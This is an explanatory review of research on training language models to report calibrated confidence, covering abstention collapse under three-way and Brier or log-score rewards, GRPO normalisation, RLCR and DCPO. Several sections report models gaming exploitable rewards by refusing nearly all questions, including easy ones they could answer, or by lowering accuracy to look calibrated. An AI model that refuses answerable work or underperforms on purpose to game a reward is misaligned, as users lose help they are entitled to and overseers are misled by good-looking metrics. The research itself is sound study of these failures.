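This construction also explains why refusing never beats an honest attempt under these rewards. At a threshold t, an answer has an expected reward of (p − t)/(1 − t). An honest report counts as an answer only where this is positive and as an abstention elsewhere, so the total cannot be negative. For correctness plus Brier, it is

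∫₀ᵖ 2(p − t) dt = p²,

the same result as before. A question with a 30% chance of success is a bad bet at a threshold of 0.5, but it is a good one at 0.1. A three-way reward with a single threshold offers only one of these bets, while an average over all thresholds includes some that are worth taking at any level of ability.

### Why a model that stops answering may not start again

Training with a three-way reward may not reach the optimal policy, even though that policy is easy to describe. Che and colleagues argue that training can instead lead a model to refuse nearly everything, including questions it can answer. Their argument involves a penalty that developers often subtract from the reward, meant to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting version. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and old models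 give to the same outputs, and a coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

Let a be the probability that the model attempts a question, and let z = ln(a/(1 − a)) be its log-odds. At z = 0 the model answers half the time, and at a large negative z it almost always refuses. Training changes z, so we need to know how a small change in z affects the reward and the KL penalty.

1. An attempt has an expected reward of m = (1 + λ)p − λ and an abstention earns 0. The average reward on the question is therefore a · m.
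2. A small increase in z raises a at the rate a(1 − a). The slope of the reward is therefore a(1 − a) · m.
3. If the starting model answers with probability a₀ and log-odds z₀, the KL divergence for the choice between answering and refusing is a · ln(a/a₀) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − a₀)). Its slope with respect to a is z − z₀.
4. Multiplying by the rate from step 2 gives the slope with respect to z, which is a(1 − a) · (z − z₀).

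Subtracting β times the KL slope from the reward slope gives the total push on z:

a(1 − a) · [m − β(z − z₀)].

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both parts and approaches zero as the model stops answering. The table shows its effect on an easy question with p = 0.95, a penalty of 4.5, β = 0.01 and a starting model that answers 88% of the time. All the numbers in the table are pushes towards answering.

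| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Push from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

The reward's push toward answering fades because a model that rarely answers is rarely rewarded for it. The KL penalty's push fades too because the penalty is limited even when the model refuses every question. If a model that starts out answering 88% of questions stops answering, the divergence cannot exceed ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, that is a penalty of about 0.02 points per question. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, answering everything loses more than 100 times as much.

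Reversing the direction of the KL divergence used in the usual language-model training penalty would keep the penalty from fading. The reversed divergence has slope a − a₀, which stays close to −0.88 when the model has stopped answering, so it still pulls the model back towards answering. Che and colleagues also show that an entropy bonus, a common reward for keeping the model's choices varied, fades in the same way as the usual penalty.

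### How hard questions silence easy ones

The fading factor slows training but doesn't change its direction. If every question had its own z, each would eventually settle at z₀ + m/β. The easy question above has a positive m, so the model would learn to answer it, and it would learn to refuse the hard ones. Che and colleagues prove that a model of this kind doesn't collapse.

A language model uses the same parameters for all questions. In Che and colleagues' simplified model, z is the sum of a baseline shared by all questions and a term that depends on a signal of how likely the answer is to be correct. The signal passes through a function, which they call a bounded readout, that keeps it between 0 and 1.

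Lowering the baseline makes the model refuse more questions of every kind. In the mixture with 80% hard questions, the hard ones push the baseline down with a strength of 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5, while the easy ones push it up with a strength of only 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145, so it falls quickly. By the time the model might learn to separate the two groups, it rarely answers either, and both learning signals are weak.

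The collapse in this simplified model requires three conditions:

- Answering everything has a negative expected reward, which means that average accuracy is below the break-even accuracy.
- The questions share a bounded readout.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the collapse. When all three hold, the average reward starts negative and rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who looks only at the reward curve would see steady improvement.

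The collapse is temporary. The rare remaining answers gradually shift towards easy questions, until answering earns a positive reward on average. But this may take very long, because the time needed grows exponentially with how sharply the readout must separate the questions. In one simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the average reward turned positive after about 11,500 units of training time. A version of the model that always took the more likely option, answering or refusing, did not start answering again until between 30,000 and 50,000 units. With a stronger or weaker signal of correctness, it had still not done so after 10 million.

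### What group normalization does to the penalty

The training algorithm can also change the threshold. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

Suppose that 15 of 16 attempts are refusals and one is an answer. If the answer is correct, the average reward is 1/16, the standard deviation is √15/16, and the answer's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If it is wrong and the penalty is 9, the average is −9/16, the standard deviation is 9√15/16, and the advantage is −√15, as it would be with a penalty of 1 or 100.

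Once answers are this rare, GRPO behaves as if the penalty were always 1, and the break-even accuracy moves to one half. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should refuse questions on which its accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.82. Che and colleagues show that GRPO pushes the model to answer these questions when answers are rare and to refuse them when answers are common. The model settles at on the order of one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it abstains on these questions. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, as DAPO does, doesn't prevent the collapse. It makes each training step more effective but requires proportionally more attempts per step.

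Changing the reward for abstaining also changes the advantages of the other answers. Pan and colleagues considered a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, where p is the model's accuracy on the question, estimated from its own attempts. Abstaining is therefore rewarded more on hard questions. Suppose a group of eight has one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. The estimated accuracy is 0.2 (one correct out of five attempts), so each abstention receives 0.6 instead of 0. This raises the average and spread of the group's rewards, which lowers the correct answer's advantage from about 1.98 to 1.34, so the model learns less from a rare success. To avoid this, Pan and colleagues calculate the advantages with the ordinary three-way reward, then adjust only the advantages of the abstentions.

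### The proposed repair

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. After training, the system shows an answer only if the stated confidence is above a chosen threshold. Because the model cannot abstain during training, its probability of answering cannot fall to zero.

The Brier reward differs because its slope has no factor of a(1 − a). If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c, the expected reward changes with c at the rate 2(p − c). When a model states 0 on a question with p = 0.95, the slope is 1.9, the largest upward slope possible on that question.

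This advantage is less certain if the model writes its confidence as ordinary text. It then samples the number, and a fading factor returns if it almost always writes 0. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models tend to start out overconfident, but that is an observation about current models, not part of the proof.

A Brier reward alone would bring back the incentive to fail on purpose, so the repair adds a reward α for a correct answer. The full reward is

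α · (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − c)².

If the stated confidence c is fixed, the expected reward changes at the rate α − 1 + 2c as the chance of being correct rises. With α = 0, this rate is negative whenever c is below one half. With α = 1, the reward is correctness plus the Brier term and a constant, and the rate is zero at c = 0. Che and colleagues therefore recommend setting α above 1, so that a model that always fails and reports zero confidence can still increase its expected reward by becoming more accurate.

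This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof that α = 1 is enough, because the proof compares the rewards of finished policies. Che and colleagues study how strongly training pushes a model away from total failure, and at α = 1 that push vanishes at the starting point.

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that a model learns to report its confidence honestly if part of the confidence range gives no learning signal. In one simulation, Che and colleagues made the Brier reward constant for all confidences below 0.75. Honest reports still earned the maximum reward, though other reports could now earn it too, and the learned confidence got stuck at 0.7499.

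### From the simplified model to language models

Che and colleagues extend their proof to models that write full responses, but only if separate parameters control the content of answers and refusals. An ordinary language model uses the same parameters for both, so the proof does not cover it. To test whether the collapse happens anyway, they trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5 models on short factual questions, using the mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy questions. Each response had to start with one of two words, one that began an answer and one that refused and ended the response. They used a training method without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that step could not have caused any collapse.

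In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering across 500 easy test questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right throughout training. At the end of training, the learning signal from the reward was exactly zero on a fixed set of test prompts, and the signal from the KL penalty was almost zero.

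A control experiment gives the strongest evidence that training on hard questions caused the model to refuse easy ones. When Che and colleagues repeated the runs but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model's probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median of 1.0 before training ended at step 8,000. The average recovered only to 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. The late recovery matches the theory, but one run cannot show how long a collapse usually lasts.

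Training on answers and confidence reports, with α = 2, had the opposite effect. In the smaller model, the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run with the larger model ended with confidence above the threshold on 98% of questions, an accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

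These runs show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but Che and colleagues chose conditions that made it likely. They built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they made the model choose between answering and refusing with a single word. They did not test models that reason first and refuse in their own words. The confidence numbers came from a small added component that reads the model's internal state, so the repair is untested for models that write their confidence as text.

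### Why some three-way rewards have worked

TruthRL, which trains models with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and its extension TIAR both reduced false answers without making models refuse everything. Che and colleagues give three reasons why these results need not contradict their theory.

GRPO's normalization tends to treat every penalty as 1, so setting the penalty to 1 avoids this distortion and keeps the threshold at one half. It does not prevent a collapse if average accuracy is below 50%.

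They also suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them did not lose points, for example because the questions were carefully selected or came with documents. This would explain the results, but they did not measure it in either case.

Finally, they note that average reward would also rise if the model were collapsing, so the rise is not evidence of success. This is true but matters little here, because Pan and colleagues also measured accuracy, which TIAR largely preserved. A model that refused everything would have had near-zero accuracy.

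The difficulty of the training questions is therefore the most plausible explanation, and a penalty of 1 is not safe on every set of questions. When the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, it scored more than 36 leading models with +1, 0 and −1, and only three finished above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training the others with this reward on similar questions would at first push them towards refusing. They assume that each model refuses whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cutoff, and they describe this assumption as the least rigorous step in that analysis.

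## Training runs that reward correctness and confidence together

RLCR's reward is correctness plus the Brier score. Models trained with it write their confidence as part of the response, unlike the models in Che and colleagues' repair.

### The RLCR experiments

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. The model had to give its reasoning, answer, analysis of uncertainty and confidence number in that order. A response in this format earned an extra reward, even if its answer was a refusal. The model wrote 32 responses to each question. They trained it with GRPO, but left out the algorithm's division by the standard deviation and used no KL penalty.

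One training set came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. In the original version, each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. Damani and colleagues made 20,000 training examples with eight paragraphs each. A third of the examples kept both useful paragraphs, a third kept only one, and a third kept neither, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly.

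The other training set had 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics collection. Damani and colleagues kept only problems that had numerical answers and that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved at most 70% of the time.

For comparison, they trained the same base model with a correctness-only reward and asked it for a confidence number after it had answered. This baseline is easy to beat on calibration because the model had not been trained to give one. A harder baseline used a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier, which read the question and the first model's response and predicted whether the answer was correct.

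The table shows results for models trained on HotpotQA. The first four columns of figures cover 1,000 HotpotQA test questions with both useful paragraphs present. The last two are averages over six unfamiliar datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

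| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA is lower by nine questions in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The model's better calibration did not come from refusing to answer or failing on purpose.

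The correctness-only figures are as expected for a model that reports near-certainty every time. A model that reports a confidence of 1.0 for every answer and gets 63% right has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5.

RLCR's Brier score is less impressive than its ECE. A model that stated a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would score about 0.24, not far from RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's confidence numbers are only moderately helpful for separating right answers from wrong ones, and on HotpotQA the classifier is nearly as good. RLCR has the practical advantage of needing only one model.

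The difference is larger on unfamiliar datasets, where RLCR's AUROC is 0.68 and the classifier's is 0.58, but an ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the RLCR model's confidence in answers that contradicted one another often added up to more than 1. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence still gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

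Two repeats with other models gave similar results. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR reached 61.3% accuracy on HotpotQA, against 61.7% for correctness-only training, and its ECE was 0.09 against 0.38. With Qwen3-8B, the accuracies were 61.8% and 62.7%, but RLCR's ECE was still 0.23, against 0.36. The Qwen3-8B run provides little evidence about whether RLCR slows learning, because that model's accuracy was already 61.1% before training.

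### Mathematics and the variant that lost accuracy

On mathematics, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy and correctness-only training reached 72.9%, both well above the base model's 56.1%. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier did better than RLCR here, with the same ECE and a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67).

The RLCR model's analyses of its mathematics were also rather generic. Damani and colleagues tried to improve them by first training the model to imitate 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, and then applying RLCR. This variant had the best calibration on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.78, and was 72.2% accurate. On unfamiliar datasets, however, its accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR and 52.5% for correctness-only training.

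Damani and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often identified the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. A formatting habit explains this better than deliberate wrong answers do, because the model had practised on thousands of problems whose answers were all numbers, and its accuracy on those problems had not dropped. Adding an instruction not to give arbitrary numbers as answers to non-mathematical questions raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets to 49.8%.

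### Separating the reward from the written analysis

RLCR changes the reward used in correctness-only training and also makes the model write about its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by telling the RLCR model to skip the uncertainty analysis at test time, and by giving the correctness-only model the prompt that asks for one.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE, unfamiliar | Average length on HotpotQA (tokens) |
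|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness only, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Asking for an analysis lowers the correctness-only model's ECE by just 0.03 on HotpotQA, and the RLCR model keeps most of its advantage without the analysis. A developer who wants shorter responses could therefore drop the analysis and accept somewhat worse calibration.

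How much the analysis adds to the reasoning depends on the size of the classifier reading it. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from responses that included an analysis. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without it, presumably because it could detect weak points from the reasoning alone.

### Other ways to train a confidence report

A few months before RLCR, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained confidence reports with a clipped log score and no reward for correctness. Applied to a whole response, this reward would make refusal the best policy. They avoided that by generating the answer first, treating it as fixed, and training only the next step, in which the model wrote its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward for confidence is therefore separate from the answer, and the model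 can't earn anything by answering badly.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A classifier trained on the model's internal state had a slightly better ECE (0.019) but a worse AUROC (0.82). The same training also lowered the model's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although AUROC rose.

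Holding the answers fixed removes the incentive to fail, but accuracy can still change because the confidence training changes parameters that the model also uses for answering. In a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. The method also can't teach the model to answer better, so it suits a model that has already learned its task.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, checked self-reports against the model's own consistency instead of an answer key. The model gives an answer and adds "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. It makes ten attempts at each question, and a language-comparison model groups the answers by meaning. "Sure" earns the confidence reward if at least five of the ten answers agree with the one given, and "unsure" earns it if fewer do.

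A model could exploit this by giving the same wrong answer ten times and saying "sure" each time. An and Xu added a reward for correct answers to prevent that, but its weight matters. Suppose both rewards are worth 1 point and the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If it judges its own consistency correctly 80% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.9 points on average. Ten identical replies of "I don't know", all marked "sure", would earn 1 point each. A large enough reward for correctness would make the honest attempt score higher on that question, but refusing could still score higher on harder ones.

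An and Xu trained models on fill-in-the-blank factual questions and measured how well they both answered what they knew and abstained on what they didn't, combined into one score. On TriviaQA, which was outside the training data, their Llama-3-8B model scored 70.8, compared with 65.0 for the best alternative they tested. On the kind of question used in training, it scored 74.3, while a method based on imitating examples scored 79.0. As with confidence numbers, the gain from reinforcement learning was clearest on questions outside the training data.

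Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used proper scoring rules to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. They measured the logarithmic gain in the ratio of accurate answers to hallucinations. On the difficult BeyondAIME problems, their model had a gain of 0.806, compared with 0.207 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. This gain measures how well a model handles uncertainty about its answers, so the higher score does not mean that the small model is better at mathematics.

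On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration can transfer between subjects and improve separately from accuracy. RLCR's results on unfamiliar datasets support the claim about transfer, though much of the calibration error remained.

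### Whether one reward for both costs accuracy

The near-equal accuracies in the RLCR experiments suggest that a joint reward barely lowers accuracy, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that correctness and accurate confidence conflict as aims within a single training signal. In their experiments, a joint reward lowered accuracy on every mathematics benchmark they used.

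Under the correctness-plus-Brier reward, a correct answer earns 0.99 with a stated confidence of 0.9 but only 0.51 with a stated confidence of 0.3. Because GRPO gives every word in a response the same advantage, training reinforces the reasoning in the lower-confidence response less strongly, even though only its confidence number was worse.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the conflict is built in. Let R be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the confidence attached to the response, and let ℓ be the calibration loss, which depends on the model's average confidence c. They compare the direction of training that most improves accuracy with the direction that most improves calibration, and find that the overlap between the two is

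−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ).

For an overconfident model, the loss rises with confidence, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. Cov(R, φ) is positive too if correct responses tend to have higher confidence. The overlap is then negative, so a step towards one aim moves the model away from the other. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer high-confidence responses, but those are the ones most likely to be right.

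However, the derivation leaves out an important effect. A change in the mix of responses alters accuracy as well as average confidence, but the derivation holds accuracy fixed. Suppose half of a model's responses are careful, with 80% correct and a stated confidence of 0.95, and half are careless, with 20% correct and a stated confidence of 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.50. If the careless share rises to 60%, average confidence falls to 0.89, but accuracy falls to 0.44. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.40 to 0.45, so calibration worsens.

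Shifting probability from wrong responses to correct ones raises average confidence by at most as much as it raises accuracy, because confidence can't exceed 1. The shift therefore doesn't widen the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. The conflict that Ma and colleagues prove applies when the accuracy target is frozen, whereas RLCR scores each response against its own outcome.

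The tension in RLCR is strongest at low confidence, where a correct answer earns little more than a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 0.2, the difference is 0.4 points, compared with 1 point under a correctness-only reward. On difficult problems, variation in stated confidence can therefore more easily obscure the signal from correctness.

### The separated design and its results

Ma and colleagues propose an alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence number. The reward for correctness trains only the text before the marker, and the reward for confidence trains only the number. DCPO trains both parts at the same time, whereas Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept the answers fixed.

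The confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of this answer's correctness and the share of correct answers among the eight attempts at the question. That share is a steadier guide to the question's difficulty than a single result, while the individual result helps the model distinguish its correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

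This reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time and can't tell which attempts succeeded. The target is 0.65 for a correct attempt and 0.15 for a wrong one. Reporting 0.15, half the true chance, gives the smallest average distance from these targets. In a joint reward, a flaw like this might also affect the answers, but this confidence reward never trains the answer, so the model still has no reason to fail on purpose.

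Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaler, a set of mathematics problems, and tested it on five sets of competition-style problems. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, no confidence requested | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, confidence requested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

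(In the first row, the confidence is the probability that the model assigned to its own response.)

DCPO matches the accuracy of correctness-only training and beats RLCR by 4.3 points. The last row is the most direct evidence for separating the rewards, because it shows DCPO without that separation. Accuracy drops by 3.5 points and the ECE doubles.

The second row shows that asking the model trained only for correctness to state a confidence lowers its accuracy by 3 points, even though it received no confidence reward. Compared with this row, RLCR is only 0.9 points behind, the same difference that Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA. But the DCPO model also states a confidence and loses no accuracy, so the extra task does not explain why it does better than RLCR.

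RLCR scores lower than DCPO, and more than half of the gap comes from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, which have only 30 problems each. On the 2024 exam, DCPO scored 41.6% and RLCR 32.8%, a difference of roughly ten correct answers across four attempts at the exam. On MATH-500, a larger and easier set, both scored 90.2%.

Small test sets can't explain the whole pattern. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and both models were less accurate on all five sets after RLCR than after correctness-only training. The Llama model's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems was 28.8% with RLCR, 36.3% with correctness-only training and 36.5% with DCPO. On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 26.7% with RLCR, 32.0% with correctness-only training and 31.4% with DCPO.

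### Reconciling the two sets of results

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics, while Ma and colleagues found a clear loss. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

Difficulty is one possible explanation. The RLCR model in Damani and colleagues' experiments solved about 73% of its test problems, while some of the problems on which Ma and colleagues found the largest losses were much harder. This roughly fits the algebra, in which a joint reward provides a weaker signal at low confidence. Neither group tested this explanation by splitting a single training run by difficulty.

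Ma and colleagues also trained RLCR differently, using eight attempts per question instead of 32 and asking only for a confidence number, with no written analysis before it. With fewer attempts, a few badly chosen confidence numbers have more effect on the group average that GRPO compares each response to.

Damani and colleagues also tested a separated reward, but theirs did worse than the joint one. They took the model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, about the same as RLCR's, but the ECE was 0.08 instead of 0.03, and the AUROC was only 0.53. On unfamiliar datasets, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 56.2% for RLCR. They suggest that the correctness-only model may have been a poor starting point, and that learning both skills together may improve both.

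DCPO also trains both skills together, so this result is not evidence against it. It seems that confidence training works better alongside correctness training than after it, and that the two don't need to share a reward. The evidence for DCPO's advantage over RLCR comes from experiments by its own designers, but the advantage is hard to dismiss because it appears with three models and in two subjects.

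### How GRPO can cause overconfidence by itself

Another difference is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Their models predicted the probability of an event, such as a strong effect on a cell from switching off a gene, rather than assessing their own answers. They received the log score once the outcome was known. All predictions in a group were therefore scored against the same outcome.

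Suppose a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.8, for an event with a true probability of 0.7. The 0.8 prediction earns 0.13 more than the 0.7 prediction if the event happens and 0.41 less if it doesn't. On average, the honest prediction of 0.7 earns about 0.03 more.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better prediction in a group of two an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, no matter how much their scores differ. The prediction of 0.8 is better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Training now favours it, and by the same logic would then favour 0.9 over 0.8. The scoring rule was proper because of its extra penalty for being confidently wrong, and the division removes that penalty.

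In a simulation with 20 types of event, GRPO drove the predictions to the highest or lowest probability available. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation and 0.002 when it didn't. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real gene-editing experiments. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also gave well-calibrated models.

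The result applies only partly to a model's confidence in its own answers. A group of those answers usually includes both right and wrong ones, so its members don't share one outcome. If the model gives the same answer in every attempt, all members share an outcome and the bias could appear. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score produces a similar bias in their setting, but they did not train a model with it.

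Damani and colleagues left out the division, partly because they thought it might hinder learning from extreme miscalibration. Ma and colleagues include it in their description of GRPO, and DCPO applies it to both rewards. If Ma and colleagues also used it in their version of RLCR, they tested a somewhat different method from the original. But models trained with DCPO are still much better calibrated than models trained only for correctness, so the division's effect evidently depends on the rest of the design.

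### Small models, short answers and checkable tasks

The models in these experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models may be more likely to exploit a reward for calibration by failing on purpose. If so, the fact that these models did not refuse to answer is only weak evidence that larger ones won't.

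On HotpotQA, the RLCR model kept trying to answer, but so did the model that Damani and colleagues trained with correctness plus the log score, a reward with a known loophole. That model had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07. The RLCR model's behaviour on this dataset therefore does not show that its Brier score reward, which has no such loophole, prevented refusal.

The tasks all have either short answers, such as a name, a number, or a choice from a list, or a mechanical test of success, such as whether a program passes its tests. A long medical or legal answer may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and readers can't tell from a single confidence score which to trust. These experiments did not test whether a model trained on short answers would accurately report its confidence in each claim of a long one.

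## Training runs in which the confidence reward taught models to stop answering

Damani and colleagues trained a model with correctness plus the log score as its reward. The model kept answering questions, although refusing the harder ones would have earned a higher reward. Tan and colleagues tested that reward and three other exploitable ones on more datasets. Some of their models stopped answering hard questions, some stopped answering any questions, and others kept answering as before.

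### Three models, four datasets and 13 rewards

The models were Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google. The BigMath and DeepMath-103K datasets contain mathematics problems. The other two datasets were HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified, a version that removes two of the ten paragraphs supplied with each question. Easy questions are missing two irrelevant paragraphs, medium questions are missing one useful and one irrelevant paragraph, and hard questions are missing both useful paragraphs, so the model has to answer them from memory.

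Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on all four datasets, Qwen 3 on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, and Gemma on HotpotQA-Modified only. They used 13 rewards in each case:

- four exploitable rewards: the Brier score alone, the log score alone, correctness plus twice Brier, and correctness plus the log score at full weight
- the log score at reduced weight, which is safe at every confidence the models could state
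- the eight safe rewards on the spectrum from correctness-only to the Brier-log hybrid

That makes 91 combinations, and the results include one training run for each. Each step used 64 questions with eight responses per question. Qwen 2.5 trained for 500 steps, Qwen 3 for 150 or 200, and Gemma for 60. As in RLCR, the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation. A correctly formatted response earned a bonus whether or not its answer was right, so a refusal in the correct format could earn it too.

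The instructions told the models that their score depended on both correctness and confidence, and that they should maximize it. The instructions were the same for every reward, so they can't explain differences in results between rewards. A model trained without these instructions might take longer to find the exploit.

The grader marked refusals as wrong, so Tan and colleagues counted them separately. They had two other language models, GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3, classify each response as an attempt, a claim that the question lacked information, or some other abstention. They did this only for responses from Qwen 3 and Gemma. For Qwen 2.5, the evidence of abstention is its accuracy, its stated confidence and a few sample responses. The two judges' counts show the same general pattern but sometimes differ in size. After Gemma had trained on correctness plus twice Brier,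 for example, one judge counted abstentions on 67% of the hard questions and the other on 84%. The abstention rates below are from GPT-OSS-20B, which usually gave the lower count on HotpotQA-Modified.

### Total collapse

When the Brier score or the log score was the whole reward, Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell to 0.03% or less at every difficulty level on every dataset. Before reinforcement learning, it had answered 16% to 44% of questions correctly, depending on the dataset.

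Qwen 3 abstained on 99.9% of DeepMath questions after training on the log score and on 98.8% after training on the Brier score, compared with 1.4% after correctness-only training. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 3 abstained about 95% of the time under either score, and Gemma abstained at least 97% of the time.

These models are almost perfectly calibrated. Qwen 2.5's ECE was about 0.005 on every dataset, the lowest possible value for a model that is always wrong, because the program converts a stated confidence of 0 to about 0.005. Gemma's figures under the Brier score imply that its stated confidence stayed at 5 out of 100 on every question. It loses only 0.003 points per question this way, so the reward provided little incentive to go lower.

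The collapse shows why An and Xu added a reward for correct answers to their confidence reward.

### Giving up on hard questions

The table shows Qwen 2.5 after training on HotpotQA-Modified.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | ECE, all questions | Brier score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
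| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Calibration improves with each row, but accuracy falls sharply in the last two. A developer who compared these models by ECE or Brier score would pick the one that answers the fewest questions correctly.

The pattern fits the break-even accuracies, which are about 65% for correctness plus the log score and 50% for correctness plus twice Brier. Under the log score, an average question at any of the three difficulty levels is worth refusing. Compared with correctness-only training, the model lost 68% of its correct answers on easy questions and 90% on hard ones. Under twice Brier, an average easy question is still worth answering, and the model lost only 16% of its correct answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones.

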